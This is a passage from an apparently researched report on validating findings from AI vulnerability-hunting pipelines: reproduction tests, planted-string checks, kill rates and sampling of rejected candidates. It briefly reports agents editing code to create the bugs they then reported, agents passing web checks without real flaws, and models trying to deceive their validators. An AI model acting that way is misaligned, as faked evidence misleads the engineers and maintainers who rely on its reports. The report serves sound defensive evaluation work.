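Dragos lets through only findings that an agent can demonstrate three times from a clean start. In one run, 748 agents used 68.7 million tokens and confirmed no findings. Every attempt failed because the test account didn't have permission to reach the code under test. After the team fixed the account, the pipeline confirmed 12 findings, four of them critical, from the same candidates, using 3.7 million tokens.

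If the team had accepted the first run, the stage would have deleted every true finding on the list. The team couldn't have detected this from a precision figure, because there were no reported findings to calculate one from. The company now recommends running a cheap check, before any expensive run, to confirm that the test reaches the relevant code.

Google warns that failing to reproduce a vulnerability doesn't prove the report false, and that reproducing it doesn't prove the bug is exploitable everywhere. Cloudflare puts plausible candidates that need manual reproduction in a separate category. Its agents can also request missing tools or test environments, and the system reruns the task once someone provides them. By June 2026, the agents had made 25,472 such requests across 128 code repositories.

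Cloudflare confirms a finding only if it has a test that runs on the original code, because agents sometimes edited the program to create the bug they then reported. The company treats a finding without a working test as fake.

Running the software also corrected exaggerated claims. Dragos combined surviving findings into ten longer attack paths and tried them on a live copy of its product. Five worked completely, four worked in part and one failed. The pipeline had rated eight of the ten as critical from the source code, but only two kept that rating after the test. A final critic then read the arguments for the nine paths that had worked fully or partly and sent eight back for correction.

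That critic receives the full argument, unlike the earlier refuters, because its job is to find overstatement in it. Dragos keeps each finding and prints the critic's comments unedited beside it, so an engineer can read both.

### Checks that use no AI

In 2025, XBOW required its agents to supply evidence that ordinary code could check, rather than letting models judge their own findings. Dolan-Gavitt told the Black Hat conference that asking a language model whether a vulnerability was real still produced very high false positive rates.

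One method was to plant a random string where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it. If the agent returned the string, it had got past the protection. A persuasive argument can't substitute for the string, and guessing it is practically impossible.

Checks without a planted string were easier to fool. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which an agent passed a check for web page flaws without finding one, because the checker accepted something the agent could produce by other means. Even planted strings can give a kind of false positive when a product deliberately allows access to them, as some home storage devices do.

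The method also misses flaws that don't leave evidence a program can recognise, such as a mistake in a company's business rules. Requiring stronger evidence excludes more false claims but also more true ones, which Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged as a design choice. Like POPPER, the method accepts a finding only if it has positive support.

By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities in software from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged programs. Twenty-two had received CVE numbers and most of the others were pending. XBOW had about 650 more issues still to report. Finding the maintainers and sending the reports had proved the hardest part to automate.

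Dolan-Gavitt thought the case against AI validation might weaken, citing models that had checked their own proofs at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, an undated podcast page, calls validation one of the hardest problems in AI security and mentions models that try to deceive their validators. That is consistent with XBOW's 2025 choice to rely only on non-AI checks, but it doesn't establish whether the company still does so.

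Cloudflare and Dragos fall between these positions. They use models to discard weak candidates and require a practical test for many or all of the rest. This takes less work than testing everything, but unlike XBOW's method, it allows a model to discard an untested finding based on reasoning alone.

### From kill rates to accepted reports

The security company Xint suggests asking three questions about any model's vulnerability count: how many severe findings the model flagged, how much work it took to validate them, and what share were false. The figures for the pipelines in the table mostly address the first question. Dragos describes the share of candidates rejected before a human sees them, 60 to 90% across its runs, as "the product".

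A change in the kill rate is just as hard to interpret. Cloudflare reports that its validator went from rejecting 40% of candidates to rejecting 11%, and plausibly attributes this to better information for the hunters. If the validator's *k* stayed at 80% and its *f* at 10%, the share of true candidates would have risen from 57% to about 99%, and nearly every surviving finding would be true. But the kill rate would fall by the same amount if the share of true candidates stayed at 57% while *k* dropped from 80% to 20% and *f* from 10% to 4%. Precision would then have fallen from 86% to about 62%.

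Cloudflare's other counts can't settle this either. About 12,057 of the 20,799 raw candidates survived, but the 42% that didn't include duplicates and findings sent elsewhere as well as rejections. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or in the wrong repository, which left 7,245 to send to its engineers. The number that the engineers agreed with would be a much better measure of precision.

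Acceptance by maintainers is a better signal because they know the code and don't share the models' training. They also decide outside the pipeline, so a stricter refuter can't raise the number of accepted findings just by deleting more. In Agarwal's security campaigns, maintainers or vulnerability authorities had accepted 12 findings, four with CVE numbers and eight as merged fixes without one. If each came from a different one of the 36 or so candidates that passed the pipeline, about a third were accepted.

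One third is a lower limit on precision, since some findings were still under review and others may never have been submitted. The paper doesn't give the number of reports sent or the number refused, both of which are needed to calculate the acceptance rate properly.

Acceptance also depends on whether maintainers were asked to merge a fix or confirm a vulnerability. Merging a fix shows that they thought the change worthwhile, but not necessarily that they saw a vulnerability. Two of the eight merged fixes, both in wolfSSL, have a disputed CVE status. curl's maintainers likewise confirmed far more defects than vulnerabilities among the reports from Anthropic's scanner.

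Maintainers never see the candidates a pipeline rejects, so we can't tell from what they accept how many true findings it lost. Agarwal's count gives only a hint, with one of the 12 accepted findings (8%), the lcms2 bug, having been wrongly rejected before a person reversed the decision. The share of true findings wrongly rejected could be much higher, because any that stayed rejected could not have appeared among the 12.

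### Sampling the killed candidates

Cloudflare doesn't claim a false-negative rate, reasoning that no one has a complete list of the real bugs in a codebase. That is a good reason not to publish recall. But any true findings the refuter loses are among the candidates it rejected, so a team can estimate how many there are by checking a random sample of the rejected candidates.

The large Dragos run killed about 1,650 candidates and left 440. Suppose a team with the same numbers examined 100 randomly chosen kills and found three real vulnerabilities. The best estimate would be about 50 true findings lost in total. If 60% of the survivors were true, *f* would be about 16%. With only three cases, the number lost could be anywhere from about 10 to 140, and *f* from about 4% to 35%. Even if the sample contained no real vulnerabilities, nearly 50 could still have been lost.

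Tencent's developers needed 10 to 20 minutes per warning, so checking 100 rejected findings at that rate would take 17 to 33 hours. Some would take much longer because the reviewer has to check the finding independently. A reviewer who only rereads the refuter's argument may accept it for the same reason the pipeline did. Mixing in findings that passed and hiding the verdicts would reduce that risk. Wrongly rejecting high-severity findings does the most harm, so the sample should include more of them, with the estimate weighted to correct for this.

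A small human-labelled sample can be enough to estimate totals. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that Jain and colleagues' correction for lenient judges needed only five labelled datasets. Recovering particular findings would still require searching through those the refutation stage rejected.

Agarwal proposes automating part of that search. After the reviewers unanimously reject a finding, a new agent that hasn't seen the earlier arguments would try to show that the finding is real. This resembles the step that saved the lcms2 bug, but Agarwal hasn't tested it. The new agent could share the reviewers' blind spots and miss the same findings, so it can't replace the random sample.

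Before using its source-reading methods on new code, Dragos required each one to rediscover at least four of six known attack paths. With so few paths, a method that finds four could have a true recall anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The test also covers the hunters and refuters together, so it can't show whether the hunters failed to find a missed path or the refuters rejected it.

One of the six entries was wrong. A refuter ran test inputs against the software component and found that it blocked the supposed attack by default. Dragos corrected its answer key and now expects its pipelines to reject that entry. An audit of killed candidates should also test the labels, both those that mark a candidate as real and those that mark it as false.

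False kills can also affect later scans. Dragos stores its refutations so that the next scan doesn't recheck the same claims, and Agarwal tells new hunters which kinds of candidates failed before. Both practices save money, but a true finding killed once may never be reconsidered. A correct kill can also become wrong later, for example when a developer removes the check it relied on. According to its documentation, Anthropic's plugin records which version of the code each scan examined. Recording the version with every kill would let a pipeline reconsider the finding when the cited lines change.
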